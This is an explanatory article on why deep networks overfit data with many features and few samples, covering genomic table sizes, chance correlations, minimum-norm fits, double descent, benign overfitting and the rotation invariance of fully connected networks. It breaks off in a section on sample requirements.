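# Deep networks on data with many features and few samples: why they overfit, and how convolutional and transformer architectures fare

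## What data have far more features than samples?

Deep neural networks make predictions by passing an input through several layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, which they learn from examples. They have worked best when they have millions of examples, such as photographs or text passages. Molecular biology data usually have few examples and many measurements for each. A laboratory can measure the activity of 20,000 genes in a tumour but may have only 80 tumours. Statisticians call such data *wide*, or high-dimensional with low sample size (HDLSS). A network trained on wide data can reproduce every training example and still fail on the next patient, which is called overfitting.

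Researchers have tried several kinds of network on wide data. Fully connected networks give every input its own weights. Convolutional networks, long the standard tool for recognising images, slide one small set of weights along the input. Transformers, the design behind language models, compute how much attention to give every other part of the input when processing each part. The performance of all these networks depends a good deal on whether they are trained *from scratch*, using only the task's samples, or first *pretrained* on other data.

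The data form a table in which each row is a *sample*, one measured case such as a patient, and each column is a *feature*, one measured input such as the expression of a gene (how much RNA the cells make from it). The number of samples is n and the number of features is p, and a table is wide when p is much larger than n. In most tasks, each sample also has a *label*, the value to predict, such as a tumour type or a crop's yield. Wide tables were a problem before the current interest in deep learning. *Kendall's tau in high-dimensional genomic parsimony* (Sen, 2008) describes an experiment that recorded 1,900 genes on 48 microarrays, the chips that measure many genes at once.

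### How wide real tables are

Two gene-expression datasets appear repeatedly in the literature. ALLAML covers 72 patients with acute leukaemia, and the task is to tell the lymphoblastic form from the myeloid form. GLI_85 covers 85 gliomas, a kind of brain tumour. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) gives the split as 26 tumours of grade III and 59 of grade IV, the more aggressive grade. *KGroups* (2026) tests a feature-selection method on these two and 12 other biological benchmark datasets. The 14 datasets range from 50 to 203 samples.

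Tables get wider when researchers combine several kinds of measurement on the same patients. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) uses an ovarian cancer set of 284 patients and 60,443 columns: the expression of 14,229 genes, the number of copies of 21,104 genes in the tumour, 24,797 measurements of DNA methylation (chemical tags that can silence a gene) and 313 microRNAs (short RNAs that regulate other genes). The total depends on how the data are cleaned. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) removes columns with duplicated names and counts 56,147 for the same cancer.

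In genotype tables the features are usually SNPs, single positions in the genome where individuals commonly differ. Each entry is the number of copies of one variant that the individual carries (0, 1 or 2). Breeders use these tables to predict traits from DNA. *Artificial intelligence meets genomic selection* (Montesinos-López, Montesinos-López and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 plant datasets, and *Genomic prediction of feed efficiency in boars by deep learning* (Onabanjo, Meuwissen and colleagues, 2025) uses two large pig populations. Human biobanks are larger still. *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders* describes the UK Biobank, a research collection of volunteers' DNA and health data, where chips read about 800,000 variants in nearly half a million people.

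Single-cell tables have one row per cell and one column per gene. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 23 such datasets in *Precision and Accuracy in Quantitative Measurement of Gene Expression*. One of them, from human prefrontal cortex, appears twice below because its ratio of genes to samples depends on what counts as a sample.

| Table | Samples | Features | Features per sample | Source |
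|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLAML, leukaemia | 72 patients | 7,129 | 99 | López-García and colleagues |
| GLI_85, glioma | 85 tumours | 22,283 | 262 | López-García and colleagues |
| Ovarian cancer, four measurements joined | 284 patients | 60,443 | 213 | Kolberg and colleagues |
| Groundnut genotypes | 318 lines | 8,268 | 26 | Montesinos-López and colleagues |
| Wheat genotypes, largest set | 1,403 lines | 78,606 | 56 | Montesinos-López and colleagues |
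| Boar genotypes, sire line | 15,711 animals | 36,313 | 2.3 | Onabanjo and colleagues |
| UK Biobank genotypes, as measured | 489,212 people | 812,428 | 1.7 | *From Normal Variation in Sleep to Clinical Sleep Disorders* |
| Prefrontal cortex, by cell | 75,060 cells | 17,926 | 0.2 | Dai and colleagues |
| Prefrontal cortex, by tissue sample | 24 samples | 17,926 | 747 | Dai and colleagues |

Geneticists routinely *impute* variants that the genotyping chip did not read, inferring them from a reference panel of more fully sequenced genomes. In UK Biobank, this increases the number of columns from about 800,000 to 93 million. The new columns are largely predictable from the old ones, so the amount of information does not grow in proportion. Columns in molecular data are usually correlated, so p alone is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from the data.

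One chip or sequencing run measures all the features together, so one more gene costs almost nothing. Each additional patient requires a biopsy, laboratory time and often years of follow-up before anyone knows the label. Kolberg and colleagues attribute the small size of medical cohorts to cost, time and the rarity of diseases. Patients must also consent, and a hospital that sees a dozen cases of a rare tumour a year can recruit at most a dozen patients a year. Dividing patients into subtypes leaves even fewer in each class. In a colon cancer dataset that López-García and colleagues use, 260 patients fall into four classes, and the rarest class has four patients.

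### Few samples, sparse signal, sparse entries

The literature uses "small" and "sparse" for three properties that have little to do with one another.

*Few samples* simply means that n is low. ALLAML is small in this sense although it contains half a million numbers.

A *sparse signal* means that the outcome depends on only a few of the measured features. Sen assumed that only a handful of genes matter for a given disease. Kolberg and colleagues simulated genotypes with a sparse signal, keeping the set of variants that affect the trait fixed while adding more and more variants that have no effect. The signal stays as strong, but a model has to find it among more irrelevant variants. Real signals are often not sparse. Height depends on a very large number of variants with tiny effects, and *Genomic prediction of complex human traits* found that for height and body mass index, a linear model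 that kept all 267,912 SNPs predicted better than models that kept only a selection.

*Sparse entries* means that most values in the table are zero. In the datasets that Dai and colleagues surveyed, the average gene has a value of zero in 90% of single cells. Some of those zeros occur because the gene is silent, and others because the method missed the few RNA molecules present. Pooling the cells of one type from one person reduced the share of zeros to 40%. According to *Consequences and opportunities arising due to sparser single-cell RNA-seq datasets*, the average dataset had 704 cells in 2015 and 58,654 in 2020, and datasets with more cells tended to have a lower share of non-zero values.

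Features that are mostly zero cause a practical problem for networks, which usually receive *standardised* inputs: the software subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. López-García and colleagues calculate that if a yes-or-no feature is present in one training sample in a thousand, standardising turns each "yes" into a value of about 30. Ordinary features seldom go beyond 3 or 4, so one such entry can outweigh the rest of the row.

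### The effective number of samples

Statistical methods generally assume that samples are independent, but in molecular data they often are not. For example, cells from one donor share that donor's genes and environment. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* (Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld, 2021) compared pancreatic cells from 43 people and found that, for every cell type checked, cells from the same person resembled each other more than cells from different people did.

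A formula from Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, shows how much this costs. Let each donor give m cells, and let ρ be the correlation between two cells of the same donor, which equals the share of a gene's total variance that lies between donors. The variance of the gene's average is then larger than it would be for independent cells by the factor

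1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 1,000 cells per donor and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 50. Dividing the number of cells by the factor gives an *effective number of samples*. With 10,000 cells from each of ten donors and the same correlation, the factor is about 500, so the 100,000 cells are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. Sequencing more cells from the same donors barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed the number of donors divided by ρ, which is also 200 here. Adding ten donors would double the effective number.

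Even 200 is too high a count when every cell from a donor has the same label. If the task is to tell sick people from healthy ones, ten donors provide only ten labelled cases. Labels can also vary within a donor. *A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood* (Oesinghaus, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports data on 9,697,974 immune cells from 12 donors, with each donor's cells exposed to 90 different signalling proteins. The millions of cells do help to describe the effects of these proteins, but there are still only 12 people from whom to judge whether the effects hold for people in general.

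Treating cells as independent samples can produce many false positives. Zimmerman and colleagues simulated comparisons between two groups of people in which no gene truly differed, and applied a widely used test at a threshold that should give a false positive 5% of the time. With five people per group and 50 cells from each person, the test gave a false positive in 56% of cases. With 500 cells from each person, the rate rose to 86%. A similar problem seems to have affected the first single-cell study of Alzheimer's disease, which found most of its altered genes in neurons, the most abundant cells. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* pooled each patient's cells before testing and found 96% of the altered genes in microglia, the brain's immune cells.

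Related animals, plants and people overlap in the same way, though less completely. The 15,711 boars in the table above come from 9,336 litters, so many of them are brothers. For wheat, *Harnessing big data for enhanced genome-wide prediction in winter wheat breeding* found a correlation of 0.60 between prediction accuracy for grain yield and the number of training lines divided by the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity. A thousand lines from a narrow breeding pool therefore give more accurate predictions than a thousand from a diverse one, as long as the new lines come from the same pool.

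How much a training sample helps also depends on how closely it is related to the individuals being predicted. *Training set design in genomic prediction with multiple biparental families* cites a maize study in which 375 half-siblings predicted a family's traits only as well as 50 full siblings did. Effects learned within a family may also not carry over to unrelated individuals. If siblings or twins are split between the training and test data, the test results look better than they should, and *Current best practices and future opportunities for reproducible findings* warns psychiatry researchers against this. Benchmark comparisons can also count the same patients twice. They often include both ALLAML and a dataset named "leukemia", which contains the same 72 patients with their expression values rounded into categories.

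### How researchers score a model

*Training error* is a model's error on the samples it learned from, and *test error* is its error on samples it has never seen. Only test error indicates how the model will do on new patients. *A review of model evaluation metrics for machine learning* describes a model that predicted how people with schizophrenia would fare in the drug trial it was trained on, but did no better than chance in other trials. The review adds that a researcher who tries enough models on one test set will eventually find one that does well by luck. Careful studies therefore use a separate *validation* set to choose among models and settings.

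With so few samples, most studies use cross-validation rather than setting some aside permanently for testing. López-García and colleagues split GLI_85 into three parts, train on two and test on the third, rotating until each part has served as the test set. They repeat this ten times with new splits. Each test part holds about 28 tumours, so classifying one more tumour correctly raises the accuracy on that part by about 3.5 percentage points. Repetition averages out the differences between splits, but there are still only 85 tumours.

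The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For gliomas, it is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen grade IV tumour a higher score for being grade IV than a randomly chosen grade III tumour. GLI_85 has 59 grade IV and 26 grade III gliomas, which form 1,534 such pairs, and the AUROC over the whole set is the fraction of pairs in the right order, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is less misleading than accuracy when one class dominates. For example, a model that calls every glioma in GLI_85 grade IV has an accuracy of 69% but an AUROC of 0.5.

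### The simple models that networks have to beat

*Regularisation* is any penalty, constraint, noise or stopping rule that limits what a model can fit. The simplest alternatives to deep networks are linear models with a penalty. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training picks the weights that minimise the prediction error plus the penalty.

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks every weight towards zero without removing any, and spreads the weight across correlated features. GBLUP, the standard method in breeding, uses a matrix of genetic similarity between individuals and is equivalent to ridge regression on the SNPs.

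The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. In the experiments in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, it kept about 36 of the 22,283 genes in GLI_85. When several genes carry the same information, the lasso tends to keep only one, chosen rather arbitrarily.

The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so it can drop most features while keeping groups of correlated ones together. It is the standard simple baseline for wide data.

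A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each a sequence of tests such as whether a gene's expression is above some level. Each tree is trained on a random resampling of the training samples, and each test uses a feature from a new, small random subset. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel in the average.

Gradient boosting also combines many trees, but builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is the best-known software for this. Both tree methods don't use features that never help separate the classes, but with thousands of features, some useless ones will seem to help by chance.

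### What a fully connected layer adds

The basic deep competitor is the multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit in a layer has its own weight for every input. It multiplies each input by its weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the *bias*) and applies a simple non-linear function. Onabanjo and colleagues write the whole layer as H = φ(XW + b), where X holds the inputs, W the weights and b the biases, and φ is the non-linear function. The outputs H become the inputs of the next layer. Without φ, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear model. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training samples.

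Wide data increase the number of weights in a network's first layer. A layer of 128 units that takes 20,000 genes as input has 20,000 × 128 = 2.56 million weights. The network that Onabanjo and colleagues trained on the sire line had 96 units in its first layer, and so about 3.5 million weights there. With 10,896 boars in the training data, that is about 320 weights per animal. On GLI_85, a first layer of 128 units would have more than 33,000 weights per tumour.

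## Why does a network overfit when features outnumber samples?

A linear model with one weight per gene already perfectly fits every training set with more genes than tumours, so overfitting does not require the more than 33,000 first-layer weights per tumour in the glioma network described above. The linear model also shows most of what goes wrong in the network.

### Why a perfect fit always exists

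To fit n samples exactly, a linear model must satisfy n equations, each setting the weighted sum of one sample's features equal to its label. The unknowns are the p weights. When p is at least n, the equations have a solution for any labels, as long as the samples are in *general position*, meaning that no sample's row of features is a weighted sum of the other rows. Continuous measurements such as expression levels practically always meet this condition. Genotypes can break it. For example, identical twins can have the same row, and then no weights fit both if their labels differ.

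A linear model fitted to ALLAML has 72 equations to satisfy and 7,129 unknowns. Even if the two diagnoses were assigned to the 72 patients at random, the model would still fit them, using only 72 of the genes. The same problem arises in classification. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, point out that with far more features than samples, a flat boundary can always separate two classes of continuous data. Shen, Er and Yin (2020), in *The classification for High-dimension low-sample size data*, discuss an extreme form of this separation called *data piling*, in which a linear classifier gives every training sample of a class the same score. They treat it as a kind of overfitting because it erases all differences between samples within a class.

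Deep networks have so many weights that they can fit their training data perfectly even when samples outnumber features. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which standard networks did so even after the experimenters replaced the real labels with random ones. Zero training error on wide data is therefore no evidence that the genes are related to the disease. Infinitely many perfect fits exist, and the test error depends on which one training reaches.

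### Chance correlations

Suppose we measure 20,000 genes in 100 patients, and none of the genes is related to the label. Each gene will still show some correlation with the label by chance. This correlation roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, so the standard deviation here is 0.1. Any one gene will seldom have a correlation above 0.2 or below -0.2.

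With 20,000 genes, the strongest correlation is the largest of 20,000 such draws. A standard normal draw lands more than 4.06 from zero about once in 20,000 times, so we should expect about one gene that far out:

largest chance correlation ≈ 4.06 / √100 ≈ 0.4

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) proved the general version for independent features, which is that n times the square of the largest chance correlation behaves like the largest of the squares of p normal draws. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of one feature's chance correlation. Under that distribution, the largest correlation among the 20,000 genes exceeds 0.4 slightly more than half the time.

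The number of features matters less than the number of patients. Increasing the features from 20,000 to 2 million raises the figure only to about 0.48, while increasing the patients from 100 to 400 halves it.

Chance correlations easily obscure real ones. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) shows that when there are many features, a noise feature can correlate with the outcome more strongly than any true one does. In the example with 100 patients, about 50 of the unrelated genes will have a correlation beyond 0.3, so a gene with a real correlation of 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from them.

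Combinations of genes make accidental correlations stronger, as *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) found when it simulated the best combination of four unrelated variables. Roughly, the best noise gene explains about 16% of the variation in the label (0.4 squared), the best of the remaining genes explains about 16% of what is left, and so on. After ten genes only about 17% is left unexplained, so the fitted and actual labels have an entirely accidental correlation of 0.91.

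Fan and colleagues predicted the expression of one gene, CHRNA6, in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso selected 25 of them, and an ordinary regression on those 25 gave fitted values that had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. By the rough calculation above, if the 47,292 measurements were independent and pure noise, 25 of them could be chosen to reach a correlation above 0.99. Real measurements are correlated, so they would reach less, but the 0.92 on its own is not evidence of any relationship.

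### Which perfect fit does training reach?

*Gradient descent* is the name for the small-step training described earlier. For a linear model with squared error, one step is

new w = w + t · Xᵀ(y − Xw)

where X is the table of samples, y the labels, w the weights and t the step size. The part after t is a weighted sum of the rows of X, in other words of the training samples. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of training samples for ever. Only one perfect fit has that form:

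w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

This is also the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which statisticians call the *minimum-norm* fit. The weights are small because of the starting point and the update rule, even though training does not penalize large weights.

When the genes are standardised and uncorrelated, and p is much larger than n, the formula gives each gene a weight of approximately n/p times its correlation with the label in the training samples, whether that correlation is real or accidental. If one gene has a true correlation of 0.5 with a two-class label and the other 19,999 are noise, the real gene contributes 0.25 units to the variance of the model's score for a new patient. Each noise gene contributes only about 0.01, but together they contribute 200. The model fits every training patient exactly, but because of this combined noise its AUROC on new patients is only about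 0.51, compared with 0.79 for the real gene alone.

The same thing can be put in terms of the *true* weight vector, the weights that would predict best given unlimited data. The training samples span n of the p dimensions of feature space, and the minimum-norm fit can only recover the part of the true weights that lies in that span. With uncorrelated features, this is on average n/p of the squared length, or 0.5% for 100 patients and 20,000 genes. Hastie and colleagues derive the resulting test error, beyond the noise that no model can predict. For large n and p, with p greater than n, it is

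r²(1 − n/p) + σ² / (p/n − 1)

where r² is the variance of the signal and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. In the example this comes to 0.995r² + 0.005σ². A model that ignored the genes and predicted the average for everybody would have an error of r². The perfect fit is therefore barely better than that, and when the noise is at least as strong as the signal it is always worse.

The model has fitted all the noise in the training labels, but the noise term adds almost nothing to the test error because the noise is spread thinly over 20,000 weights. Nearly all of the error comes from signal that the model missed.

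### The geometry of wide data

Hall and colleagues treated each sample as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, then kept the number of samples fixed while the number of features, p, grew. If the features are independent standard normal values, the distance between any two samples approaches √(2p), and the lines from the origin to them become perpendicular. With 20,000 features, the distances are about 200, give or take 1, and the angles are within about half a degree of 90°. All the samples are about equally far from each other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, but in many more dimensions.

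When the linear model memorises its training data, its weights are a sum of the training samples, each multiplied by roughly its own label. A training patient's sample lines up with its own term in the sum, so the model predicts the right label. A new patient's sample is nearly perpendicular to every term, so its score is close to zero whatever the patient's diagnosis.

Methods that compare distances have the same difficulty. Suppose that 20 genes differ between two tumour types, each by one standard deviation, and the other 19,980 do not. Two tumours of the same type are then 200.00 apart on average, and two tumours of different types are 200.05 apart. The distance between any two tumours varies randomly by about 1, which is about 20 times the difference. Hall and colleagues show that conventional classifiers eventually assign every new sample to the same class if the total number of features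 keeps growing but only a limited number separate the classes.

Their proof assumed that the features are close to independent, but genes are not. *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions* (Ahn, Marron and colleagues, 2007) established an equivalent result without that assumption. Correlation across the whole table still weakens the effect. If every pair of 20,000 genes has a correlation of just 0.1, the distances vary by about 7% instead of 0.5%, as much as they would with 100 independent genes.

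### How correlated genes change the picture

Genes tend to rise and fall in groups because the same cell types or biological process affect many of them. In the earlier simple case, where every pair of genes has a correlation of 0.1, the table has one dominant direction, along which all the genes rise and fall together. The variance along it is about 2,000, compared with 0.9 along every other direction.

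Suppose that the label depends on this shared pattern. Along a direction with variance λ, the minimum-norm fit recovers approximately the share

nλ / (nλ + T)

of the true weight, where T is the total variance in all the other directions. Here nλ is about 200,000 and T about 18,000, so the fit recovers 92% of the weight and misses less than 1% of the signal's variance. For uncorrelated genes, λ is 1 and T is about 20,000, which gives 0.5% again.

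T has the same role in this formula as the penalty in ridge regression. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) proved a precise version of this in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*. If one adds a very large number of random columns to a table, the minimum-norm fit to the enlarged table approaches ridge regression on the original table, with a penalty equal to the total variance of the added columns. Thousands of irrelevant genes can therefore act as a ridge penalty.

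The built-in penalty can be too strong. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 samples with weakly correlated features that all affected the outcome equally. The best ridge penalty was positive with 50 features but −150 with 1,000, because the irrelevant directions had already shrunk the weights too much. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies how the best penalty depends on the strength of the signal, the ratio of features to samples and the correlations between features.

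Hastie and colleagues analysed a similar case in which a few hidden factors determine the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of those factors. Once p exceeds n, the test error of the minimum-norm fit keeps falling as p grows, because each new feature measures the same factors again and the measurement noise averages out.

This holds only if the label follows a shared pattern. If the label depends on variation in one gene that is independent of the others, the variance along the relevant direction is about 0.9, and the fit recovers about 0.5% of the weight, the same as without correlation.

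### Why the number of weights is not the explanation

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit accidental ones. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the size at which a model first fits every training sample. Test error peaks at about that size and then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U, a pattern they called *double descent*.

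One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training set only the weights of the second. With 10,000 random features, the same as the number of images, the model fitted the training data but could not classify new digits. With more features, its accuracy improved and eventually passed that of the best small model. A second experiment used a fully connected network with all its weights trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes. Its error on new digits peaked at about 40,000 weights, the number of images times the number of classes, or only about 50 hidden units.

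Test error peaks when a model has as many weights as samples, because only one set of weights then fits the data perfectly, and those weights may be extreme. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (McKelvey, 2023) explains the peak's location using the smallest *singular value* of the data table, which is close to zero when some sample is almost a weighted sum of the others. Computing the fit involves dividing by this number, so a tiny value produces huge weights. Adding features moves it away from zero and also allows more perfect fits, some with much smaller weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a curve through ten points. With 40 random features, the length of the weight vector (on a common scale) was 695. With 4,000 features, it was 159 and the curve was smoother.

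In the formula of Hastie and colleagues, the noise contributes 10σ² when p is 1.1 times n, σ² when p is twice n, and only 0.005σ² when p is 200 times n. For 100 patients and one output, the peak would be at around 100 weights. With 20,000 genes, a first layer of 128 units has 2.56 million weights and a single unit has 20,000, so both are far beyond the peak. Cutting the layer from 128 units to one would also leave the same 100 patients and the same chance correlations.

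However, double descent does not guarantee a good model. With uncorrelated features, the error stays high even after the second descent. If the signal is five times as strong as the noise, the lowest error beyond the peak occurs when p is about 1.8 times n, where the fit still misses about 70% of what the genes could explain. As p grows further, the error climbs slowly back towards that of predicting the average. Hastie and colleagues also found that for uncorrelated features, a well-chosen ridge penalty always beats the minimum-norm fit.

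Some of the work on double descent predates the term. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work going back to 1989, including a 1998 paper titled "Regularization by adding redundant features". In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) analysed features that are plentiful but individually too weak to select sensibly, as in many tables of molecular data. They contrast this with a "prescient" model that is given the features in the best possible order, which researchers with wide data rarely know.

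### When interpolation does little harm

*Benign overfitting* means fitting noisy training labels exactly and still predicting almost as well as possible. Whether it happens depends on the data as well as the method. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) applied the minimum-norm fit to two simulated problems and got good predictions on one but extremely poor ones on the other. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which properties of the features determine whether overfitting is benign.

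Their conditions concern the variances of the data along its principal directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. These are the *eigenvalues* of the covariance matrix. Split the list after the first k, choosing the smallest k for which the sum of the remaining variances is well above n times the largest of them. The extra test error from noise is then, up to a constant factor, σ² times

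k/n + n/R, where R = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

R is an effective count of the low-variance directions. If they all have the same variance, R is their number. The first term is the usual error from estimating k important directions from n samples. The second term is small when the noise can spread over many more low-variance directions than there are samples.

The fit must also keep the signal, which Bartlett and colleagues' bound guarantees if the total variance divided by λ₁ is small compared with n. The table applies both conditions to the two examples with 100 patients and 20,000 standardised genes.

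| Quantity | Uncorrelated genes | Correlation of 0.1 between all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance, λ₁ | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Total variance divided by λ₁ | 20,000 | 10 |
| The same, divided by n (should be small) | 200 | 0.1 |
| Noise term, k/n + n/R (should be small) | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Weight recovered along the true direction | 0.5% | 92%, if the label follows the shared pattern |

Both tables pass the noise test, but only the correlated one passes the signal test. Passing both is hard because the small variances must be numerous enough to absorb the noise without adding up to so much that they obscure the signal. Bartlett and colleagues found that in a space of infinite dimension, only a narrow range of variance patterns meets both conditions. It is easier with finite data. A few strong directions plus a little independent noise in every feature are enough if p is much larger than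 n and the total noise variance is much smaller than n times the largest variance, but not vanishingly small.

### Do molecular data meet the conditions?

Gene expression fits that description fairly well, and Kobak and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They used a dataset of 64 rats, with the expression of 3,116 liver genes and ten clinical chemistry measurements for each rat. They predicted each measurement by ridge regression with different penalties and estimated the error by cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a clearly positive penalty was best, and weaker penalties led to overfitting. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried, which fit the training data almost perfectly, was best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for four more. They report the same effect in several other genomics datasets.

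This result comes from linear models predicting outcomes that probably suit them. Liver damage changes many genes at once, so the clinical measurements are likely to follow high-variance directions, which is how Kobak and colleagues interpret their result. A label that depends on a single mutated gene, or on a small change in a few genes, would not follow them. For such a label, the formula above predicts a perfect fit to the training data that is nearly useless on new samples, even with the same expression table.

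Genotypes are probably less favourable. Neighbouring SNPs are correlated, but SNPs far apart on the genome are nearly independent in unrelated people, so no direction has a dominant share of the variance. Close relatives, as in breeding populations, share long stretches of DNA, which restores some high-variance directions. Sparse tables have a separate problem. If a mutation occurs in only one training patient, the model can use that column to help fit that patient's label, and the weight it learns carries no information about other patients.

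There are few direct tests of double descent on biological data. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) describes the phenomenon as unexplored in real biological datasets. It tests for double descent in decision trees and gradient boosting models trained to predict resistance to the drug isoniazid from the genomes of tuberculosis bacteria. Point mutations cause this resistance, so the shared-pattern argument does not obviously apply.

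### From linear models to deep networks

Part of the linear argument applies exactly to a fully connected network, where each training step also changes a first-layer unit's weights by a weighted sum of the training samples. The network can therefore learn only along the n directions that its samples span, and with uncorrelated features a new patient is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Unlike a linear model, a network must start from random weights, because its units would stay identical if all the weights started at zero. Unless a penalty shrinks them, the random weights in the other p − n directions stay unchanged, and a new patient's features pass through them and add noise to the prediction.

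The rest of the analogy holds only when a network is very wide and starts from suitable random values. Its weights then hardly move during training, and its output is approximately a linear function of the weights. Gradient descent finds a minimum-norm fit, this time using a huge number of random features that the network computes from the genes. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) found that, in a model of this kind, very large models that fit the training data exactly can be optimal when the signal is strong relative to the noise.

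Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not cover even this special case, because the random features do not meet its assumptions, and they call extending it to deep networks an important open problem. Hastie and colleagues add that practical networks learn their features from the data rather than keeping random ones, which could considerably change how a perfect fit behaves. Learning to concentrate on the right genes could help, but the network would have to identify them from the same 100 labels, and some of the 20,000 genes have a correlation of 0.4 with those labels by chance.

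## Why do fully connected networks miss a sparse signal?

Finding one relevant gene among 20,000 doesn't have to take many patients. Suppose that each gene is either on or off, and that one gene determines the diagnosis exactly. Every other gene matches the diagnosis by chance, about half the time, so each new patient rules out about half of the remaining wrong genes. After 15 patients, fewer than one wrong gene remains on average. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent can need thousands of patients for a task this simple, however deep or wide it is, because of a symmetry in the way it learns.

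### What rotation invariance means

Each column of a table is an axis of feature space. Rotating these axes replaces the columns with weighted mixtures of them that preserve all distances and angles between samples. With two genes, A and B, a rotation by 45° gives the new columns (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2. No information is lost, since rotating back recovers the original table. But a label that depended only on gene A now depends on both new columns. With 20,000 genes, a random rotation spreads the one relevant gene over all 20,000 columns.

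Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm rotation-invariant if its predictions stay the same when one rotates both the training samples and the new sample. If L[S](x) is the prediction for sample x after training on the set S, this means that

L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

for every rotation M. If the algorithm uses random numbers, such as random starting weights, the two predictions need only have the same probability distribution.

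Ridge regression is rotation-invariant because a rotation does not change the sum of the squared weights. The lasso is not rotation-invariant because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which a rotation can change. A model with a weight of 1 on gene A and 0 on gene B has an absolute sum of 1, but after the 45° rotation the same model has two weights of 0.71 and an absolute sum of 1.41. The lasso therefore tends to select models that use few of the original columns. Decision trees also depend on the original columns, because each of their tests uses one column.

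### Why a fully connected network has this property

The later layers of the network receive only the dot product of a sample x with each first-layer unit's weights w. We can compare a network trained on the original table with one trained on a rotated copy.

1. The starting weights are random and come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent normal values with equal variance. A rotated set of starting weights is then exactly as likely as the original set, so we can assume that the second network starts with the first one's weights, rotated.
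2. Rotating both w and x leaves their sum of products unchanged. All the units therefore produce the same outputs in both networks, and the prediction errors are the same.
3. Gradient descent changes each unit's weights by a multiple of x, and the multiple depends only on those outputs and errors. The change in the second network is the rotated version of the change in the first.
4. After the step, the second network's weights are still the first one's weights, rotated. The same holds after every later step, so the two networks make the same prediction for a new sample.

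This proof is from *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020). It assumes almost nothing about the later layers, so adding more of them does not remove the symmetry. Standardising the features depends on the original columns, but it happens before training, and the network is still rotation-invariant on the standardised table.

Whether the symmetry holds also depends on the training method. According to *Why are convolutional nets more sample-efficient than fully-connected nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020), gradient descent on random batches of samples preserves it, with or without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) and a penalty on squared weights. A penalty on absolute weights breaks the symmetry, as do Adam and AdaGrad, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. Even with these methods,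 reordering the features or flipping their signs does not affect a network's predictions.

The theorems below therefore do not strictly cover networks trained with Adam. The choice of axes matters for Adam in practice. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that training got worse when they randomly rotated the parameter space of transformers. But a method that depends on the axes is not necessarily good at finding a few relevant features.

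### Growth with p or with log p

Ng proved that for every rotation-invariant algorithm, there is a task that should be easy but requires many samples. The label is 1 if one particular feature is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, yet the algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to p/ε, where p is the number of features, to reach an error rate of ε with high probability.

The proof starts from the classical result that, for any algorithm, some flat boundary in p dimensions takes on the order of p samples to learn. Ng rotates the space until this boundary depends only on the first feature. A rotation-invariant algorithm does exactly as well on both tasks, so it still needs on the order of p samples.

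Logistic regression, a linear model that turns the weighted sum into a probability, does much better with the lasso's L1 penalty, which penalizes absolute weights. Ng showed that with this penalty, the number of samples it needs grows as log p times a polynomial in the number of relevant features and a few other quantities.

Suppose that 10 of 20,000 genes are relevant. The natural logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9, so if the requirement is proportional to the number of relevant genes, it is about

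10 × 9.9 ≈ 100 samples

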